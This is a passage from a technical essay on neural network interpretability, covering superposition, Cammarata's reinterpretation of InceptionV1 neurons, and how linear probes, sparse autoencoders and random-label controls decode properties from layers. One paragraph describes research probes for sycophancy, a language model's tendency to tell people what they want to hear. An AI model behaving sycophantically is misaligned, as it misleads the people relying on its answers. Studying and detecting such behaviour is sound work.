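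*Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes small experiments that fit this explanation. The tasks included computing absolute values, and the networks had enough neurons for a perfect solution in which every neuron had one meaning. Training usually got stuck at a solution with a small error. Much wider networks reached zero error but still had polysemantic neurons.

A neuron can also seem polysemantic because its one meaning is unfamiliar to the researcher. One reply to the post imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and finds a direction that tracks entropy. Its activation rises when a system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The researcher might conclude that the direction has two unrelated meanings because they don't know that both changes increase entropy.

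### A new reading of the cat-and-car neuron

Nick Cammarata, who worked on *Zoom In*, now thinks he and his colleagues made a mistake of this kind. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he withdrew the best-known evidence for superposition in InceptionV1. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on Nick Cammarata's essay, explains how he reinterpreted neuron 4e:55. The earlier method synthesised whatever image raised the neuron's activation most. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so whiskers and fur tended to appear in the result even if the neuron was responding to something else. Cammarata's team constrained the synthesis to stay close to the way real images activate the neuron. They also looked at which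 images lowered its activation most.

By this account, 4e:55 detects V shapes. Its activation increases for the pointed face of a fox, flames, the front of a car and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. It decreases for round faces, balls and wheels.

This directly contradicts the 2020 reading. Both readings rely partly on synthesised images, which are weak evidence on their own. *Zoom In* describes better tests, which Olah and colleagues used to check InceptionV1's curve detectors. They drew artificial curves at controlled angles and rotated photographs until the neurons stopped responding. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, a plain drawing of a V should activate it, and a cat's face with no V-shaped outline should not. The V-shape label would also have to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs.

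Cammarata also withdrew the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. In InceptionV1, a neuron that detects cars connects to neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. In 2020 the team thought the network was storing the car feature across the dog neurons, for later layers to recover from the combination. Cammarata's team has since traced the circuit further and removed connections to see what changed. They found no later neuron that recovers the car feature this way. Cammarata reports that the supposed dog neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera. A car seen from the front fits that description, and its signal continues into circuits for both cars and dogs.

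Checking whether later neurons read the combination is a better test of superposition than looking at the strongest images, because stored information is useless to a network that never retrieves it. But the result concerns a single circuit. Cammarata says it was the only example he ever saw and that he knows of no other published example. His finding removes a famous piece of evidence for superposition but does not show that superposition is absent elsewhere.

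### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by responding to one thing, then extends to something related, then to something related to that. In a language model, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". 高 gives a longer example from vision, in which a neuron for fields of yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and broccoli.

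Someone who saw only the ends of such a chain, "iy" and "do it yourself", would call the neuron polysemantic. If Cammarata is right, every step makes sense and the neuron's history explains why it responds to all of these things. As he describes superposition, the network could have packed its features together in many almost equally good ways, so we would learn almost nothing from a neuron's particular mixture.

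However, a chain of resemblances is easy to construct after the fact, because with enough steps a person could connect almost any two things, including rapeseed and broccoli. Saved copies of the network from different stages of training provide a fairer test, because they show whether the neuron acquired its responses in the proposed order. Cammarata says that he has watched neurons acquire responses this way and that the pattern has held everywhere he has looked. A stricter test would be to predict a neuron's next response before looking at the later copies.

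### Retraining InceptionV1

InceptionV1's last layer was the strongest evidence that single neurons respond to several things, because researchers could interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata thinks architectural problems made the later layers "overflow", and that poor visualisation tools made them look worse than they were. When he trained a version with more recent architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

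He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories but did not mix unrelated things. A single neuron in a smaller network might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for particular kinds.

高 describes an even harsher test on layer 3b of InceptionV1, which has no residual stream around it, so information can't bypass its neurons. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings, replacing ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to various round shapes.

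These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that a shortage of neurons always leads to arbitrary mixtures. They are weaker evidence against the toy model of superposition, which predicts the same outcome under some conditions. In that model, superposition helps only when features are rare, and correlated features tend to merge when the model can't represent them all separately. Curves are common in photographs, and the curves along a round edge occur together, so a network with ten neurons might well merge its curve detectors. Shrinking a layer whose features are rare and unrelated would be a stronger test.

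The improved network is also not conclusive evidence about the original, because different architectures might have different amounts of superposition. Cammarata retrained the original design, which again produced messy later layers, and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find. He says these neurons had spread to related features, though further than was useful. This evidence is more relevant, but it depends on his judgement of what counts as related.

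*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers. These autoencoders learn a large set of directions from a layer's activations. Some of the directions detected curves at angles that no single neuron covered, and others split polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. Cammarata has reportedly objected that such learned directions respond several times more broadly than the original neurons.

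Size alone probably doesn't make a vision model readable. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel reached that conclusion in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by testing how well people could understand units from nine models. Cammarata also attributes the improvement in InceptionV1 to its architecture rather than to more neurons or data.

### Compression in the residual stream

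Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in a transformer's residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. The claim is about well-trained models that are close to their full capacity, since compression is unnecessary in a network with spare capacity.

The residual stream certainly has to represent more things than it has dimensions. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* points out that a language model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens, along with more abstract properties, in a few thousand dimensions. MLP neurons are far more numerous, since every block has its own set while all the blocks share one stream.

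Linsefors's main argument against superposition in the neurons as well is that it would create too much noise. An earlier post by Linsefors, *Some costs of superposition*, sets out the basic reasoning. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, sometimes positively and sometimes negatively. If $l$ features are active at strength 1, their contributions to some other feature's reading partly cancel, and what remains is typically

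$$\text{noise} \approx \sqrt{l/d}$$

(The post originally used a worst-case overlap, which gave a much stricter limit on the number of active features. A commenter supplied the typical value used here.)

Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions and a million possible features, and a feature counts as present if its reading is above 0.5. With 10 features active, the noise in each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the threshold is five standard deviations from zero and on average fewer than one absent feature will pass it. With 20 active, the noise is 0.14 and about 200 absent features will pass. If the next layer represents those 200 at full strength alongside the 20 real ones, its noise will be 0.47 and about 140,000 absent features will pass, so 10 more active features are enough to make the code useless within two layers.

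A network could do better than this by choosing its directions carefully or by correcting errors along the way. In the earlier post, Linsefors thought superposition was probably worthwhile and called the growth of noise from layer to layer the big unknown. By November 2026, Linsefors had concluded that the drawbacks of error correction probably outweigh its benefits. If each MLP neuron has its own meaning, its nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of noise coming from the stream before the block writes its result back, but neurons that overlap add noise of their own.

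Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that divides a model's weights into simpler parts. VPD found fewer active parts in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas we would expect more under superposition. This evidence depends on VPD's accuracy, and the method might miss rare parts or combine several into one.

Toy networks provide some support for Linsefors's view. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* found that an unintended mixing of inputs in the residual stream explained the advantage of a network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, and had looked like a clear example of computation in superposition. Removing the mixing also removed the advantage. However, *Computation in superposition* describes a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names by computing in superposition. This shows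 that such a network is possible, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

Other researchers still expect superposition in both MLP neurons and the residual stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, treat MLP neurons as polysemantic and add that the residual stream causes a separate problem. Features share its limited dimensions, so two features can seem strongly connected even if they are never active together. A model's connections would therefore be hard to interpret even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

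### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations agree that a neuron can respond to both cats and cars, but they differ about what else should be true:

| Explanation | What shares a neuron | Effect of adding neurons | What later layers use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Mostly features that seldom occur together | Less sharing | Combinations that isolate each feature, with some interference |
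| Rotated features | Any features | Sharing can continue | Combinations that isolate each feature exactly |
| Chance | Different features in each training run | Fewer accidents | Combinations, where the features need separating |
| Recursive generalization | Things linked by a series of resemblances | More specific neurons | The neuron's broad meaning |

Adding neurons doesn't distinguish superposition from recursive generalization, because both predict that neurons will become more specific. A more informative test is which concepts share a neuron when a network has too few neurons to separate them all. Forks and spoons are similar and often appear together, while whales and toasters are dissimilar and almost never do. Superposition favours combining whales with toasters, whereas recursive generalization favours combining forks with spoons.

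Comparing networks from different training runs can test whether chance determines which things a neuron responds to. Gong, Lai and colleagues, in *Signal in the Noise*, found that polysemantic groupings in language models carry over between architectures and training methods, so accidents of training can't explain them all. They describe the groupings as stable associations in meaning that people don't yet fully understand. This finding doesn't rule out superposition. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues grouped features according to how often they occurred together, so superposition could produce similar groupings in two networks that learn from similar data.

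A more direct test for superposition is to look for interference. In the pentagon, activating features 1 and 3 together produced a false reading of feature 2. A researcher who suspects superposition in a real layer could look for three features with a similar arrangement, create an input that combines two of them that rarely occur together, and check whether later layers behave as if the third were present. Neither rotated features nor a neuron with one broad meaning would produce this error.

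A neuron's effect on the output also helps show why it responds to several things. Its outgoing weights are fixed, so if it represented several unrelated features in superposition, it would tend to add traces of all of them whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. A neuron can instead make the same contribution for inputs that have little in common. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when a prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords.

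## Decoding a property from a whole layer

A researcher can test whether a layer represents a property by checking whether the activations of all its neurons, taken together, predict that property. The usual tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that computes a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A probe can often decode a property that no single neuron tracks well.

### The linear probe

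Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, presented probes as a general tool for studying neural networks. They compared them to thermometers, because a probe takes a measurement at one place in the network without changing anything there. Probing for a yes-or-no property, such as whether a sentence is in French, takes five steps:

1. Run many sentences through the network, keeping its weights fixed, and record the layer's activation vector $h$ for each one.
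2. Label each sentence 1 if it is in French and 0 if it isn't.
3. Set some of the examples aside for testing.
4. On the other examples, fit a list of weights $w$ and a bias $b$ that bring the probability $p$ below as close as possible to the labels.
5. Measure how well the probe predicts the labels of the examples set aside.

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a layer has two neurons and the probe currently has weights (2, −1) and a bias of −1. The activation vector (1.5, 0.5) gives a total of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. If the label is 1, the error is 0.18, and the fitting procedure adds a small multiple of 0.18 × (1.5, 0.5) to the weights. If the label is 0, it subtracts a small multiple of 0.82 × (1.5, 0.5), which is a much larger correction. Alain and Bengio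 point out that this procedure can't get stuck in a poor solution.

Dividing the weight vector by its length gives a direction, here (0.89, −0.45). Projecting an activation vector onto this direction shows how strongly the probe classifies the input as French.

Testing the probe on new examples is essential because a probe on a layer of 4,096 neurons has enough weights to fit 100 training examples perfectly almost always, even if their labels are random.

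Alain and Bengio used probes to predict the classes that a network was learning to recognise. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, a probe on the raw pixels got 99% of new ImageNet pictures wrong. The error fell at almost every stage of the network and reached 31% at the last one they probed. Later layers can't contain more information about a picture than its pixels do, because the network computes them from the pixels. A probe therefore measures how easily a weighted sum can extract information from a layer, not how much information the layer contains.

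A probe can also decode well from an untrained network. In a network for reading handwritten digits, layers with random weights lowered the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

### Why weak neurons work well together

Suppose a neuron's activation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and its average is 0.5 higher for French sentences than for others. The best threshold, halfway between the two averages, classifies only 60% of sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

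Now add up the activations of $n$ such neurons. The difference between the averages grows in proportion to $n$. If the neurons vary independently, the standard deviation of the sum grows only in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so the two classes move apart. If every pair of neurons has a correlation of $\rho$, the distance between the classes, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = \frac{0.5\,n}{\sqrt{n + n(n-1)\rho}}$$

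and the accuracy is $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

| Neurons in the sum | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy if every correlation is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 79% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 78% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 78% |

A hundred neurons that are each nearly useless can therefore be almost perfect together, but a small correlation between them removes much of the benefit. With a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of these neurons would do no better than ten independent ones.

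The "noise" here is the variation among inputs with the same label, since the neurons in a trained network aren't themselves noisy. French sentences differ in topic, length and tone, and neurons that respond slightly to French also respond to these other properties. Neurons that share such responses are correlated. If all 100 neurons also respond to legal language, an English contract could produce the same sum as a French recipe, and adding more neurons that respond to both French and legal language wouldn't help.

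A plain sum is not always the best combination, though. If half of the 100 correlated neurons were more active for French and half were less active, subtracting one group from the other would cancel the variation they share, and accuracy would be above 99%. For bell curves of the same shape, the best weights are

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0)$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average activation vectors for the two classes and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the neurons vary together within a class. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, describe probes that use only the difference between the averages as well as probes that include this correction.

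For example, two neurons might have a correlation of 0.8. Neuron 1 is one standard deviation more active for French, while neuron 2 has the same average for both classes. Neuron 1 alone gives an accuracy of 69%. The formula gives weights in the ratio 1 to −0.8, which raise the accuracy to 80%. Neuron 2 gets a large weight even though it doesn't respond to French, because it cancels some of neuron 1's noise, just as the untuned brain cell cancelled another cell's noise.

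The correction is hard to estimate from a small dataset, because a layer of 4,096 neurons has 8.4 million variances and covariances. This might explain a result from Tyagi and Heimersheim, who trained probes on Gemma-2-9B, a language model, to detect spam using only one to ten spam emails. Including 1,750 ordinary emails, rather than one for each spam email, raised the average AUC of their five best probes by 0.045. (AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random spam email above a random ordinary one.) The ordinary emails show which other variation the probe has to ignore. With 50 or more spam emails, the extra ordinary emails no longer improved the AUC.

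### One unit or many in image classifiers

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) compared the best single unit for a concept with a weighted combination of all the units in its layer. It mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the annotated pictures from *Network Dissection*. One test covered 682 concepts and measured how well the active region of a picture overlapped the concept's pixels. Another covered 1,189 concepts and required only deciding whether the concept appeared anywhere in the picture.

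In the last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the single unit for 76% of concepts in the overlap test and 88% in the yes-or-no test. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a combination can copy any single unit by giving the others a weight of zero, so it can do worse only if its weights are poorly fitted. Consistent with this, 103 of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse in the yes-or-no test had 20 or fewer positive training examples.

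Both tests also put the single unit at a disadvantage. In the overlap test, each unit could mark only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset. If a concept filled more than that, one unit could never cover all of it, but several units together could cover more. In the yes-or-no test, Fong and Vedaldi chose the single unit by its weight in the full combination. As the two-neuron example shows, a unit can have a large weight without being a good detector.

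The useful information about a concept was usually in more than one unit but seldom in the whole layer. In the overlap test, average performance peaked at 8 of the layer's 256 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. In the yes-or-no test, scenes needed about 15 units, and performance on most other kinds of concept stopped improving by about 50 units.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that one unit was often the best choice for many concepts. In the first layer, about 15% of units were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the overlap test. Some sharing is unavoidable because that layer has only 64 units for 682 concepts. The concepts that share a unit are also sometimes related. One unit in the last layer scored well on sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responded to the torsos of grazing animals.

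### Concept activation vectors

A probe's weights define a direction, so people can use examples to find a direction in a network for a concept they choose. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) calls such a direction a concept activation vector. To find one for stripes, a researcher collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the activation vectors of the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the boundary between them and points towards the striped side. This works even if stripes weren't labelled when the network was trained.

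The method then calculates the share of pictures in a class, such as "zebra", for which a small step in that direction would raise the score of that class. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of asking whether the concept "woman" affected how strongly a network classified someone as a doctor. This goes further than decoding because it concerns the network's output as well as the information in a layer.

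The weights in *Net2Vec* also give each concept a direction, and related concepts often have similar directions. In the overlap test, the direction closest to that of "dog" was that of "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean the same direction). Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gave a direction closest to that of "sky", but the similarity was only 0.17.

### From one neuron to a thousand in language models

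Gurnee and colleagues directly varied the number of neurons a probe could use. They trained sparse probes, each limited to $k$ neurons, for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, the largest about a hundred times the size of the smallest.

The difficulty is choosing the neurons. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about $2 \times 10^{24}$ possible sets of eight. One shortcut is to take the neurons whose average activations differ most between inputs with and without the feature. Another is to train a probe on many neurons with a penalty on large weights and keep the neurons with the largest weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared several such methods using the F1 score, which is high only if the probe finds most of the examples of a feature and raises few false alarms:

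$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

These are the averages over all models and features, using the best layer for each:

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 2 neurons | 4 neurons | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Largest difference in averages | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Largest weights in a penalised probe | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

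One well-chosen neuron beat eight random ones, so the information was spread very unevenly. The penalised probe was slightly worse at selecting one neuron but better at selecting eight, probably because it avoids selecting several neurons that respond to the same thing. The random neurons may also have been better than average, since Gurnee and colleagues first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the largest differences.

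The averages hide large differences between features. A single neuron could identify French text, and another was active on the word "return" only in code written in Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8% and had little effect on other languages. In the largest model, doing the same raised the loss on French by only 0.2%.

It took three of the early-layer neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases to recognise the phrase "social security". Their summed activations separated it almost perfectly from everything else in the data. By contrast, a probe for false statements kept improving until it used about 1,024 neurons, reaching 90% accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the probe had detected signs of an unexpected ending to the sentence, not a feature for falsehood.

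Probes needed fewer neurons in larger models for some features, such as programming languages and facts about people, but about as many for parts of speech. A probe can also need more neurons in a larger model. For example, a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for "all capitals" would need several.

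If a probe needs several neurons to decode a property, that alone is not evidence of superposition. A probe for athletes might combine one neuron for each sport, each with a clear meaning. A probe for living female football players might combine separate neurons for being alive, being a woman and playing football.

A good score from one neuron can also mislead. One neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were too rare in the probe's dataset to lower the score. The choice of negative examples matters for the same reason. A probe trained to distinguish politicians' names from random words may learn only to recognise people's names.

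### Why a probe's weights don't rank neurons

A linear probe gives every neuron a weight, but the neurons with the largest weights are not necessarily the ones that represent the property. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in a multilingual version of BERT. Their "neurons" were the 768 coordinates of each layer's output, not neurons in the sense used here, but the problem applies to both.

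Antverg and Belinkov ranked the coordinates in three ways: by their weights in a linear probe, by how much each improved the accuracy of a classifier that assumes activations follow a bell curve, and by how much their average activation differed between values of the property, such as past and present tense. They then gave the top coordinates from each ranking to both the probe and the classifier.

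In some cases, one classifier was more accurate with random coordinates, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than the other was with its own top-ranked ones. High accuracy can therefore come from a powerful classifier rather than a good ranking. The bell-curve classifier, for instance, tended to memorise the words' labels.

To find out which coordinates the model used, Antverg and Belinkov altered the top-ranked ones and looked at the word that BERT then predicted. Setting them to zero did little. In an early layer, they could usually remove about 400 of the 768 coordinates without changing the output. They had more success when they moved each coordinate towards its average for the opposite value, for example from present to past tense. They counted a change as successful if the model produced the same word in a different form, such as "slept" instead of "sleeps". The table shows the success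 rate in the last layer, with the number of altered coordinates in brackets:

| Property | Ranked by probe weights | Ranked by bell-curve classifier | Ranked by difference in averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The bell-curve ranking had chosen the best small sets for decoding, but it performed worst here. What a classifier can decode from a set of coordinates differs from what the model uses them for.

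Ranking coordinates by the simple difference in averages may have succeeded partly because it led to larger changes. The intervention moved each coordinate by an amount proportional to that same difference, so this ranking always picked the coordinates that would move furthest. Antverg and Belinkov also found that this ranking caused more errors unrelated to the property.

### Properties that a linear probe misses

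A linear probe can fail even if the layer contains the necessary information. Gurnee and colleagues recount a case in which researchers trained a network to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could not distinguish squares holding black pieces from squares holding white ones, although nonlinear probes could. A later study found that linear probes worked if they predicted whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was.

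The logic is the same as in the button problem from neuroscience. A piece is black if it belongs to the current player and black is to move, or if neither is true. No weighted sum of "belongs to the current player" and "black is to move" gives the right answer in all four cases. The researchers had first looked for each piece's color, but the network linearly represented whether the piece belonged to the current player.

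Nonlinear probes avoid this problem, but their success can be weaker evidence about the network. Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a sufficiently flexible probe may learn to compute the property itself. Their extreme example is a language model trained to write captions from the output of an image network. The language model could be called a probe, but its success wouldn't show that the image network had already represented the captions.

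Superposition can also defeat a linear probe. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) is concerned with layers that have more features than dimensions, where a probe can fail on new combinations of features. The pentagon from the toy model of superposition shows how. Its five features point at 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and a probe has to detect feature 1, which points at 0 degrees. Consider four inputs, with every active feature at strength 1:

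| Active features | Activation vector | Contains feature 1? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.59) | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | (0.19, −0.59) | Yes |
| None | (0, 0) | No |
| 2 and 5 | (0.62, 0) | No |

The point (0.19, 0) is halfway between the two "yes" inputs and also lies on the line between the two "no" inputs. A linear probe divides the plane with a straight line, so it would have to put this point on both sides to classify all four inputs correctly. A probe trained only on inputs with one feature at a time could score perfectly on them, and that score would not reveal this failure.

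### Raw activations and learned features

A probe uses labelled examples to find one direction for one property, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels. If these directions match the ones the model uses, a probe that combines a few of them should do well, especially when labelled data are scarce or unreliable.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They took the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. One kind of probe used the 16 or 128 learned features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, including logistic regression, used the raw activations.

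To make the comparison realistic, Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether researchers benefit from having the learned features as an extra option. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation examples and then scored it on new ones. With plenty of data, adding the learned features made the results slightly worse. Adding them also didn't help when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. In a direct comparison on data with wrong labels, logistic regression on raw activations did better on average than the learned features.

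Learned features also tended to do worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but 0.64 in French translations, because the feature was not active on the French phrase.

The results depended heavily on the baseline. Probes on learned features outperformed probes on raw activations on only 2.2% of tasks when both used the last token. This rose to 19.6% when only the probes on learned features could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when the probes on raw activations also had a good method for combining tokens.

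A learned feature was useful on at least one task. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that responded to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or ungrammatical. Many of the mismatched labels turned out to be wrong. An ordinary probe could also find such errors, but the single feature classified the mislabelled sentences more accurately.

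Later comparisons gave mostly similar results. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true features are known. Linear probes detected them with an average F1 of 0.97, compared with about 0.88 for the best sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's lower score therefore can't be explained by a mismatch between the labels and the real features. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports that a newer design improved only slightly on older ones across the 113 tasks, although it did better on another benchmark.

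*Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) studies a model that predicts protein structure. It compares a probe on the model's raw activations with the best single feature learned by an autoencoder. For strands, a common structure in proteins, the probe had an F1 score of 0.82 and the best feature had 0.51. But a probe on all the learned features together recovered about 97% of the raw probe's performance, so the autoencoder had kept nearly all of the information about these structures without giving each structure its own feature.

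A few learned features can also score well by chance, because among tens of thousands of directions, some will match almost any concept. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that probes still did well when the main parts of the autoencoder were fixed at random values throughout training.

The same risk applies to single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, ran the 113 tasks on MLP neurons, keeping only the strongest activations at each token. They compared the neurons with the features of transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP block using a large dictionary. The neurons did at least as well in all eight comparisons.

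The exception was two-word phrases. On 1,500 of them, neurons had a nearly perfect average AUC of 0.988, slightly below the transcoders. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski looked at the text that activated each chosen neuron most, it almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder features, the text contained the phrase in 76% of cases.

A neuron can get such a score without detecting the phrase. If a neuron responds to anything about finance, and finance makes up 2% of the text, it would respond more to "credit card" than to nearly all other text. Its AUC would be about 0.99, even though it responds just as much to "interest rate".

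Learned features may still make a probe easier to interpret. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes probes for sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The probe on learned features was less accurate than the one on raw activations, but it had a few large weights and the rest were near zero. The raw probe's weights were all small. We can infer little about neurons from this difference, because the raw activations came from the residual stream. Its axes are largely arbitrary, so even a single clean feature would usually be spread over many coordinates.

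## Whether the network uses what a decoder finds

A probe can show that a layer contains information about a property, but it can't show that later layers use that information. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 is active for French texts, neuron 2 is active for legal texts, and the next layer gives them weights of 0 and 1. A probe on this layer detects French perfectly, yet nothing later in the network depends on whether the text is French.

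Real layers can hold a lot of information that the network doesn't use. In the language model GPT-2 Small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons, and the matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ combines their activations into the 768 numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the activation space therefore have no effect on the rest of the network, but a probe on the neurons can use all of them.

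### Random labels as a control

A probe is a trained model, so a high score may come from what the probe has learned and not from the layer. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with random labels. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 possible tags, from the first layer of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one random tag, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to memorise them word by word.

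| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags, but the largest one does almost as well on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's 97.2%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real-tag and random-tag accuracy "selectivity", but "control gap" is clearer because the selectivity of a neuron is something unrelated. Dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably widen the gap.

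Ranking layers by control gap instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap was larger on the second layer (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both the real and the control labels.

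The control score may depend on the layer as well as the probe. This was a problem in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), where the new probe scored 74.5% on the control task's random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. That made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, though another check had suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

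The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says random labels are still a standard check. Researchers can also design them to catch a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the labels are shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average AUC of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

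### Properties that the task doesn't need

Even a probe with a wide control gap may detect something that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this by training networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using data in which a particular property was no help. To make tense useless, they kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar sets in which all the subjects were singular or all the objects were singular. For comparison, they trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

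They then probed all the networks for the three properties. These are the accuracies for one of their designs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Ordinary training, pretrained word vectors | Property useless, pretrained word vectors | Ordinary training, random word vectors | Property useless, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% | 69.1% |
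| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.9% | 63.8% |

The decoder's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the task needed the property. It was about 10 to 20 points lower when the network started with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones, so a considerable part of the decodable information came from earlier training on other text.

A network trained only on past-tense sentences didn't need to encode tense, but nothing in its training discouraged it from doing so. A second experiment, by Ravichander and colleagues, is more convincing. They trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. The "c" was noise, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Detection got worse in networks with fewer hidden neurons, although these networks did the main task just as well. Spare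 capacity may therefore be one reason networks keep information they don't need.

### Dead salmon and random networks

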